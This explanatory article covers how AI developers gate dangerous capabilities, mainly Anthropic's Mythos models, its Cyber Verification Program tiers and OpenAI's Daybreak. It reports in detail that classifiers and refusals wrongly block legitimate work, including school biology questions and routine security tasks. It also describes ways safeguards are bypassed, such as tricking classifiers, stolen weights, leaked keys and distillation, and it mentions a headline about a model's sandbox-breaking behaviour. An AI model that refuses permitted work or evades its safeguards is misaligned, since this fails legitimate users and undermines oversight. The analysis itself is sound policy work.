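# Restricting AI capabilities to approved users: benefits and limits

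## What does it mean to gate an AI capability?

An AI developer gates a capability when it lets only approved users have it. For example, the developer of a model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them may offer that capability to a bank or a browser maker whose identity and purpose it has checked, and refuse it to everyone else. The gate is the rule the developer enforces, and the gatekeeper is the company or government body that decides who gets access. The idea is several years old, but its largest test began in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave about fifty organisations access to a new model and withheld it from its ordinary customers because it was so good at breaking into software.

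### Weights, servers and safeguards

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, which developers produce by training, a long computation over text and other data. Anyone who has the file, and computers powerful enough to run it, can use the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Most users never have the file. They type into a website, or their own program sends a request through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program call on another. The model runs on servers belonging to the developer or a partner, and users receive only its answers. *Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between a model as information, which people can inspect and copy, and a model as a tool, which they can use without having the file. It compares access to the tool with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

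Most safeguards, meaning measures that limit what a model will do for a user, also operate on the server. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, add classifiers (programs that label requests or answers as allowed or forbidden), and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the classifiers, and nobody at the company sees what he types. He may also be able to undo the trained refusals by training the model further. OpenAI (2024), the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged in a comment to the US government that a malicious user who possesses the weights can often remove the safeguards.

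A developer can also take a service away. The announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, show that one of its restricted models, Mythos 5, went offline in 2026 and that the company later restored it for a set of US organisations once the US government had approved. On a smaller scale, OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted several state hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI says would have been impossible had it published the weights, because the groups could have run the models on their own machines. Nothing comparable works on a downloaded file. The developer can delete its own copy from the web, but the copies on other people's disks go on working, and their owners can pass them on. (Withdrawing a service has its limit too: it ends future use, and an attack program that the model has already written stays with whoever asked for it.)

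A developer that keeps a model's weights can correct its early mistakes. This matters because nobody can forecast well what people will do with a new model. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this difficulty to the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that by the time a technology's effects are plain, they are already irreversible.

A developer might serve some people and refuse others because the same AI skill can be used to protect or to harm, a property known as dual use. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report by Anthropic researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train the model to attack software. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the same improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. In their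 tests, the instruction to the model was essentially a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability in a program. The program's maintainer and an attacker could both write that paragraph. A classifier that reads only the request has little basis for telling them apart, so the developer must serve both or block both unless it learns something about who is asking.

### Between open and closed

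A developer has four options for a finished model. It can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, study and alter. It can keep the model private, which prevents outsiders from misusing it but also from examining it or benefiting from it. It can choose general release, keeping the weights on its servers and serving anyone who signs up, usually with safeguards strict enough for its least trustworthy customer. Or it can gate the model, which also keeps the weights on its servers but limits access to approved users, so the developer can let them do more than it would let the general public do.

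Gating is one form of what Shevlane calls structured access, which covers any controlled interaction between a model and its user, including a general release with enforced rules. One of the two things he asks of developers is to restrict how people use the system. Some of these use controls are built into the software, such as a model declining certain requests, while others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. Gates are procedural controls like the second option.

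The developer must also stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying the system or building their own version of it. That means withholding the weights and training code, protecting both from theft, and perhaps limiting how many questions a user can ask, since a large enough collection of answers can be used to train an imitation. Shevlane argues that the first requirement fails without the second, because however carefully a developer vets its customers, others who can easily reproduce the system can offer it with no vetting at all. He compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order. They can screen orders, but as the printing machines spread, their screening covers less of the danger, and some people have called for locks in the machines themselves.

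Shevlane thinks a developer of this kind of technology cannot publish most of a system and hold back only the dangerous part. In his example, Microsoft worried that its chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive answers, so it published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online got all of it, including the offensive answers. Developers can put technical locks on downloaded models, such as encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key, but Shevlane calls trying to control software on someone else's computer "an uphill struggle".

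### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Three years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI had tried a looser approach with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. Fearing uses such as disinformation and phishing emails, it first published only a small version with 124 million weights. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). OpenAI called this a staged release. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that some researchers thought it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

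Between the stages of the release, OpenAI gathered evidence with outside partners. A Cornell survey asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 in order of size. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest version. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse. It is hard to say what the nine-month staged release achieved, because there would also have been no strong evidence of misuse if the model had never been very dangerous.

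The delay did not stop others from replicating GPT-2. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and in November it conceded that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had criticised the policy for shutting out independent researchers while powerful actors could recreate the risks themselves. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and once OpenAI had published them it could not control what people did to them.

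OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in June 2020, keeping the weights private and offering the model through an API, at first in a private trial for approved customers and uses (OpenAI, 2020). Before an application could go live, its makers had to say how open-ended it was, what could go wrong and who the end users were. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could cut off customers who broke the rules. OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API, in this order: it would bring in revenue, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and OpenAI could respond to misuse, whereas access to a published model "cannot be adjusted". Because the API served both profit and caution, the motives behind gates have been difficult for outsiders to judge ever since.

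### A model, its behaviour, or its findings

The gates of 2026 differ in what they restrict. The broadest kind restricts access to an entire model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It had no plan to release the model generally. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also offered the model, but only to organisations on an allow-list, and it would contact those organisations itself, according to *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI was then preparing a similarly restricted model (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

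An experiment by Carlini and colleagues illustrates what worried Anthropic. They had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same exercise. But restricting the model also kept everyone without approval from using it for anything else it did well, including ordinary programming. Anthropic said it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it wanted to refine them on a less risky model first.

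Once Anthropic had such safeguards, it could gate a model's behaviour instead. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, whose classifiers block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. In the first such pair, released in June, Fable 5 passed blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The November pair does the same, except that biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

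The two configurations should perform alike outside the restricted subjects, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the gate can have little effect there. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gate does hinder people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless requests, a margin it chose to keep because the model had become more capable. A behaviour gate also leaves the full capability in the model behind the public service. Someone who tricks the classifiers gets much of a vetted user's access for that request, and someone who stole Fable's weights would have stolen Mythos as well.

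Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos, is an odd intermediate case. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without passing the vetting for Mythos itself. The product scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a human to review, and this narrow function provides some of the restriction that vetting otherwise would.

A developer can also gate what a model has found. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the software flaws the model had discovered were still unrepaired, and Carlini and colleagues shared the details only with the people responsible for the software. They published cryptographic hashes instead, which are short strings of characters computed from a document. A hash does not reveal the text, but once the document is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. The company promised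 to publish each document after the disclosure process ended, at most 135 days (90 plus 45) after it reported the flaw. Until then, the researchers concede, outsiders can hardly check some of their claims.

A gate on findings lasts a much shorter time than a gate on a model. A finding is information, so the developer cannot take it back from anyone who has learned it, and another researcher or model may find the same flaw. Publishing a fix does not end the danger immediately, because many machines keep running the old version for a while, and Mythos Preview can write exploits for those unpatched flaws too.

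### The claims and the objection

Advocates of gating expect three benefits. First, it should slow ordinary misuse, because someone acting on impulse is unlikely to complete an application. Second, it should make institutions accountable, because approved users are identified and bound by conditions, and the gatekeeper must answer for its decisions. Third, it should make misuse harder even for determined people, who would have to deceive the gatekeeper, get hold of an approved account or defeat the safeguards on the general release. These benefits are plausible, but only evidence can show how large they are.

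The objection is that a gate controls only one developer's copy of a capability and does not stop others from obtaining their own. Someone may steal the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers (distillation), or develop the same ability independently, as several groups did with GPT-2. Anthropic acknowledged in its April announcement that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the limited release was meant to let defenders begin securing the most important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available".

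By that account, a gate gives defenders a head start, which lasts from the gated release until people can get an equivalent capability elsewhere. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the launch to GPT-2's. It says the caution may be justified but also sees elements of a publicity stunt, since a company whose model leads its rivals loses little by making people wait. These readings could both be true. The head start is useful only if the gate admits the right defenders and they have enough time to fix the flaws the model finds.

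## How does an approved access channel work?

An approved channel is the account, interface or partner service through which an approved user reaches a restricted capability. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose its partners itself and invited applications only from people who maintain open-source software. By October, a bank's security team or an independent researcher could request a model of the same class through a website, and Anthropic now aims to decide the simplest applications within two days. OpenAI runs a similar programme, and successful applicants to either one get an approved channel.

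### From an invited list to open applications

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's list of invited organisations, began in April with about 50 members. On 2 June the company announced about 150 more, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). The new members came from more than 15 countries (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). Many worked in industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements before it received the model. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

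An attack on any member's software could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing 200 organisations this way is reasonable while the model is new and its safeguards are unfinished, but it leaves out most people who defend computers for a living. For example, a company that runs one town's water supply would not qualify on that measure.

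Anthropic had a separate programme for everyone else. In a footnote to its April announcement, it promised that security professionals could apply for relief if its new safeguards interfered with legitimate work. This became the first Cyber Verification Program, which was free to join but covered only Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, the company's less restricted models, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. The programme had a single level of access, and an acceptance email from September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited the relaxed safeguards to the uses the customer had described when applying. So for six months professionals could apply for relaxed safeguards on the weaker models but, unless they maintained open-source software, had to wait for an invitation to use the strongest one.

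According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, in June the company still lacked the safeguards it wanted before a wider release and knew of no other developer that had them. In the meantime, it planned to expand the Cyber Verification Program so that many more organisations could use such capabilities for specific defensive tasks.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers of approval, each with its own conditions and set of relaxed safeguards. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic promises Mythos models in every tier. Ordinary companies have since joined, including signageOS, whose software manages more than 180,000 connected devices, mostly public screens. The company now uses Mythos to look for flaws in that software, according to invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026).

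Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into the most permissive tier without requiring them to reapply or get new approval for the models they already used. It now tells most operators of critical infrastructure that the lowest tier will suit them, so an organisation it invited in April may face fewer restrictions than a similar one that applied in October.

### Filling in the application

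Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, describes the procedure as of early December 2026. The applicant needs a paid account and applies either as an individual or for an organisation. An individual must show a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and details of the person applying. Only an owner or administrator of the account can submit the form. Approval covers only that account, so a company with several must apply for each.

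Next, the applicant describes the security work and chooses a tier. The tiers are based on the kind of work. Some work is purely defensive, such as investigating a break-in or taking apart malware (malicious software) to see what it does. Other work imitates an attacker. Penetration testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, and a red team does the same over a longer period while acting like a real adversary.

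| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Also authorised penetration testing, red teaming and writing exploits | Also authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
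| Seats | No default limit (an individual's approval covers only that person) | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None set |
| Forbidden | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

Anthropic requires much more evidence after the first tier. For Defense Access, the applicant passes the identity or business check, describes the work, declares that certain security measures are in place and accepts the terms. The company then has a good idea of who the applicant is, but it relies largely on the applicant's own account of the work. A two-day target leaves little time for further checks.

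A Red Team applicant must show a track record. An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security, and supply a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house red team must name its leader, give its approximate size, prove that the company has a serious security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

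For Specialized Access, the organisation must also show that it has permission to test critical systems and list the tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

Applicants can't edit or cancel the form after submitting it. They receive the decision, or a request for more information, by email. Those who asked for a higher tier but so far qualify only for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues. Rejected applicants can still use the general release and can reapply after seven days.

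Anthropic may also reject organisations for reasons that a certificate would not resolve. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several, including that an organisation's main business is outside defence or that Anthropic cannot confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers the legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel an approved organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the capability is more likely to reach someone else or be used for another purpose.

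### Turning access on

On most products, an administrator has to set up access after approval. In Anthropic's Console, the control panel for its API, the administrator creates a separate workspace, adds the people who need the capability and switches the tier on there. The default workspace is not eligible, so a company can't accidentally relax the safeguards for all its traffic. Larger organisations on the Enterprise plan assign the tier to a job role instead.

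The software enforces some of the rules. In the two higher tiers, the Console counts seats, and every administrator of the organisation takes one. If the organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit. Other rules depend on the customer's honesty. For example, only members of the team named in the application may have a seat in the higher tiers, and Anthropic expects the customer to check that each newcomer meets the security requirements.

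Cheaper plans offer less precise control over who gets access. On a Team plan, access turns on automatically for every user and the administrator cannot limit it to particular users, so an accountant at a small company gets the same relaxed safeguards as the security engineer. Anthropic allows only Defense Access on this plan, which limits the consequences.

A customer that reaches Claude through a cloud company must also prove that it controls its cloud account by running a command there, and then wait about five business days for Mythos. Some channels add their own conditions. On AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for US government work, Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to public-sector security teams that have passed the verification programme and meet additional eligibility rules, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

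### Why the credentials expire

This vetting would be wasted if a stranger could use an approved customer's account. The most exposed part of an account is often its API key, a long password that a program sends with each request. Programmers copy keys into code and settings files, and the keys leak from there. Anyone who finds one can send requests as the customer without passing the identity check.

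Under Defense Access, API keys must expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for at most a week. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic no longer allows API keys in this tier at all. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential, so no permanent secret has to be stored in a file. In the Console, the two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off.

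People's logins need protection too. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a password plus a second proof of identity. If the second proof is a code sent to a phone, an attacker can collect it through a fake login page and use it immediately. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, work only with the genuine site. The two higher tiers already require them, and Defense Access will from 15 December.

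A stolen laptop or a dishonest employee would defeat all of these measures. Red Team applicants must therefore also attest that they run background checks, that their staff work on devices the organisation controls, and that they restrict the outside connections those devices can make. Applicants for Specialized Access must also attest that they use a single company-wide login and managed devices with malware protection. An attestation is the organisation's own declaration, so its reliability depends on the organisation.

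### Why Anthropic keeps the data

Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their requests and the model's answers, unless they have an exemption. The company says it needs the data to monitor for misuse and detect bad actors. Retention matters more in the programme than on the general release, where filters stop most dangerous requests as they arrive. Approved users are allowed to ask for exploits, so a single request reveals little about their purpose. Retained records let the company look for patterns over several weeks and search past requests after an attack, both of which can reveal more.

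Approved users accept closer surveillance, but filters remain in every tier, and Anthropic warns these users that the filters will sometimes block permitted work too. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes a trade in which specialists accept the surveillance and get Claude without its filters.

An organisation that already has an exemption from data retention for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos can use the verification programme for internal work with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic keeps nothing. Automatic filters can still act on each request as it passes, but Anthropic's staff cannot review the customer's activity afterwards. Anthropic presents this arrangement as temporary and plans to replace it with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will store the data in cloud infrastructure that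 only the customer controls, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

By default, the verification programme requires human review of the alarms that the automatic systems raise. Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells access to AI models, does not yet support this review. For now, Anthropic admits only those Bedrock customers who hold a data retention exemption, because it has agreed not to subject them to human review.

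Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It is less likely to see that activity when a customer has zero data retention.

### Why serving customers needs a second approval

A standard approval covers work on the organisation's own code, products and systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients must first join the programme, then apply separately for each service or product, with a company officer signing off. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week. A firm that skips these further applications breaks the terms and can lose its place in the programme.

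The reason is that Anthropic has vetted the firm but knows nothing about the firm's clients. If the firm built a website that passed its clients' questions on to Mythos, anyone who could pay the firm would have an approved user's access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has far less that they could misuse.

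Anthropic therefore sorts services by how close the client gets to the model:

- In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate Claude, and the client receives only work that the staff have reviewed. Applications are open.
- In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. In October Anthropic was not yet reviewing these. It now accepts applications for Defense Access, provided that data retention is on.
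- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a tool in which clients write their own instructions to the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

### How much the tiers change

Anthropic compared the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each challenge under each tier's safeguards. The safeguards for users without approval blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attempts (68%).

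With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). On this test, then, the safeguards that remain under Red Team Access did not lower the model's success rate. The big increase comes between Defense and Red Team, where Anthropic also begins to require outside evidence of an applicant's work.

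The test did not distinguish Red Team Access from Specialized Access, probably because it did not include the actions that separate them. Under Red Team Access, real-time blocks still apply to deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems. The four successes under Defense Access are only 8% of a small sample, but they mean that a person who passed a two-day review could sometimes get the model to complete a multistage operation. Anthropic considers the results good enough to justify sharing these capabilities with more defenders.

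### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy the leading AI companies were converging on. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products.

In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access and compared their responses to two related requests. The first was for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw, to check that a repair had worked. GPT-5.5 gave an approved user the demonstration, but gave an ordinary user a warning or a refusal and offered safer help, such as a tool to detect vulnerable versions. The second request was to try the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5 declined even for the approved user and suggested defensive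 checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version then reserved for a smaller group, built what the user had asked for and tested it on a practice target.

OpenAI chose these examples itself, and two requests cannot show how consistently the levels behave. They do show that the company was restricting the model's willingness to help. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Similarly, Mythos users get more help than Fable users from identical weights.

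The second example also shows a limit of both companies' programmes. The request named a target but included no proof that the user had permission to attack it. A company can verify a user once, before granting access, but it can't easily check each system the user later targets with the model. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

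Daybreak now has two tiers above the general release. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and accepts individuals and organisations. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and similar work and accepts only organisations. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check, and register a physical security key. OpenAI also disables their passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. This is stricter than Anthropic's current rule for individuals, but a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

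The two companies differ most in which models they relax. Anthropic includes its strongest models in every tier and varies what they will do. OpenAI varies both, as its rules at the end of November show:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users inside an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
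| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A researcher with Daybreak Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the same safeguards on security questions as any other customer. OpenAI's approach risks less harm if the vetting or the filters fail at the lower tier, because anyone who gets through has relaxed safeguards only on older models. Anthropic's approach gives a small defender the best model available, but depends more on filters that can distinguish defensive work from an attack.

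OpenAI also requires approved users to opt in to the relaxed safeguards. In its Codex programming app, a Daybreak switch is off by default, and the standard refusals apply until the user turns it on. The company does not let customers extend Daybreak access to their own clients, and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. A customer's contract alone does not guarantee approval.

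## How much ordinary use does a gate slow, harmful and legitimate?

A gate is most likely to stop people who have little skill, money or patience. Suppose a student who is angry with his college asks a chatbot to write an attack on a known flaw in its website's software. Under OpenAI's standard safeguards, he would probably get a warning and an invitation to apply for authorisation. Applicants now need a physical security key, among other things, and he may well calm down before the key arrives.

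The application also takes away his anonymity, because the company would have his name with his requests. It also makes misuse harder to scale up, because someone who loses a verified account needs another person's identity to open a new one, whereas a free account can be replaced in minutes with a new email address.

If Fable blocked the student's request, he would still get an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic concluded that, because of this fallback, Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

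### A worked example

The same block also stops honest people who ask for similar things, and there are far more of them. In a hypothetical example, a model has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 mean harm. If the block stops 90% of the harmful users and 5% of the honest ones, it stops 900 harmful users and 49,950 honest ones, or about 55 honest users for every harmful one.

If the company opens a verification programme that readmits 80% of the honest users it had stopped, 9,990 of them remain blocked and the ratio falls to about 11 to 1. This assumes that the company rejects every harmful applicant. The last two rows of the table cover cases where it accepts some.

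| Invented scenario | Honest users stopped | Harmful users stopped | Harmful users with access | Honest users stopped per harmful user stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block alone | 49,950 | 900 | 100 | 55.5 |
| Programme readmits 80% of the honest | 9,990 | 900 | 100 | 11.1 |
| It also readmits 10% of the harmful | 9,990 | 810 | 190 | 12.3 |
| It readmits 80% of both | 9,990 | 180 | 820 | 55.5 |

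In the third row the ratio hardly changes, but the number of harmful users with access almost doubles. The extra 90 harmful users are also more dangerous than the 100 whom the block missed, because they now have relaxed safeguards. In the last row the vetting cannot distinguish the two groups, and the ratio returns to its original value.

The people who apply also differ from typical users. About 1 in 57 of those the block stopped means harm, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all users. If they all applied and the company rejected 90% of the harmful ones, about 1 in 445 approved users would still mean harm, more than twice the rate among all users. In practice, many of the harmful users would not bother to apply, and the gate relies on this.

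The ratio of honest to harmful users blocked depends heavily on how rare harmful users are, which nobody knows. If only 1 in 10,000 users meant harm, the block alone would stop about 555 honest users for each harmful one. That could still be worthwhile if the harm were a biological weapon and the honest users merely got a weaker model's answer. It would not be worthwhile if the harm were a defaced website.

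### How often the safeguards stop honest users

Anthropic's most precise published figures on wrongful refusals leave out most of the gate, because Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards that it applies to real traffic. For its September system card, it asked its models harmless questions on sensitive subjects, in seven languages, and counted the refusals. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% on the Claude website. The highest rate was 1.54%, for Claude Sonnet 5 on the website. These rates count only the model's own refusals, and a classifier can also block a question that the model would have answered.

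When it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic reported that the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Unlike the 5% in the invented example, this figure counts sessions instead of people and includes correct triggers. It is also an average over users as different as a novelist, who might never trigger a classifier, and a biologist, who might trigger one repeatedly.

In a small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, blocking varied widely by subject. The tester gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, using 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered them all. Fable's safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, 9 on chemistry and 8 on medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The safeguards blocked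 no questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

The overall rate of 36% means little, because the tester deliberately chose several subjects close to what the classifiers were built to detect. Another 11 of the blocked questions were on virology, which Anthropic did intend to restrict. The safeguards blocked school biology more often than virology, which is more informative than the overall rate.

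Anthropic accepted this kind of error when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, the 7 August update cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

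If those tests are right, most of the original biology blocks added very little safety. The remaining blocks still affected people with the most to gain from the model. Anthropic admitted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company has since opened a separate verification programme for life scientists.

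### What it costs security workers

Defensive security workers had similar complaints about Fable 5, though these were first impressions. According to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said that it rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the safeguards sent his routine work investigating break-ins to Opus 4.8.

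A wrongful block can disrupt more than one question. In April, PiunikaWeb reported that if Claude had objected to something earlier in a conversation, it might reject a harmless follow-up, so researchers had to start the session again. SC Media, citing The Register, reported that users filed more than 30 complaints that month about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, blocking apparently harmless content. Some of these users already had an approved exemption, but the system failed to recognise it when they used the API. The number of complaints doesn't measure how often wrongful blocks happen, because many blocked users never file one.

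OpenAI's safeguards have made similar mistakes. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an update to OpenAI's Codex programming tool on 9 July began treating ordinary uploads of code to private storage as attempts to steal data, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Vaughan found that the wider problem of false positives affected site reliability engineers and even game designers. Few of these people would think of applying to a cybersecurity programme, so an approved channel does little to help them.

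Developers can reduce this disruption to legitimate use by distinguishing more finely between tasks. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic now sorts security requests into four groups, and its safeguards respond differently to each: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. For example, Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws, because the people who have a program's source code are more often its defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive software, because attackers are more likely to need that kind of search.

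A less dangerous model can also have looser safeguards. Claude Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, and Anthropic expected it to interrupt users about 85% less often than Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. Many honest users may therefore be better off with a weaker model that refuses less often.

Those who do apply for approval have to wait. A hospital that discovers a break-in tonight cannot wait two days for approval, so it needs to have applied before the emergency. Anthropic's help page gives target times but no average waits or rejection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how much legitimate work the vetting delays.

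Some organisations will not accept the conditions. Fable 5 came with a requirement that Anthropic keep users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model for this reason, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. The retention rule and the classifiers also hindered independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes several organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers withheld their private questions so that Anthropic would not have a copy.

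### The restriction that users could not see

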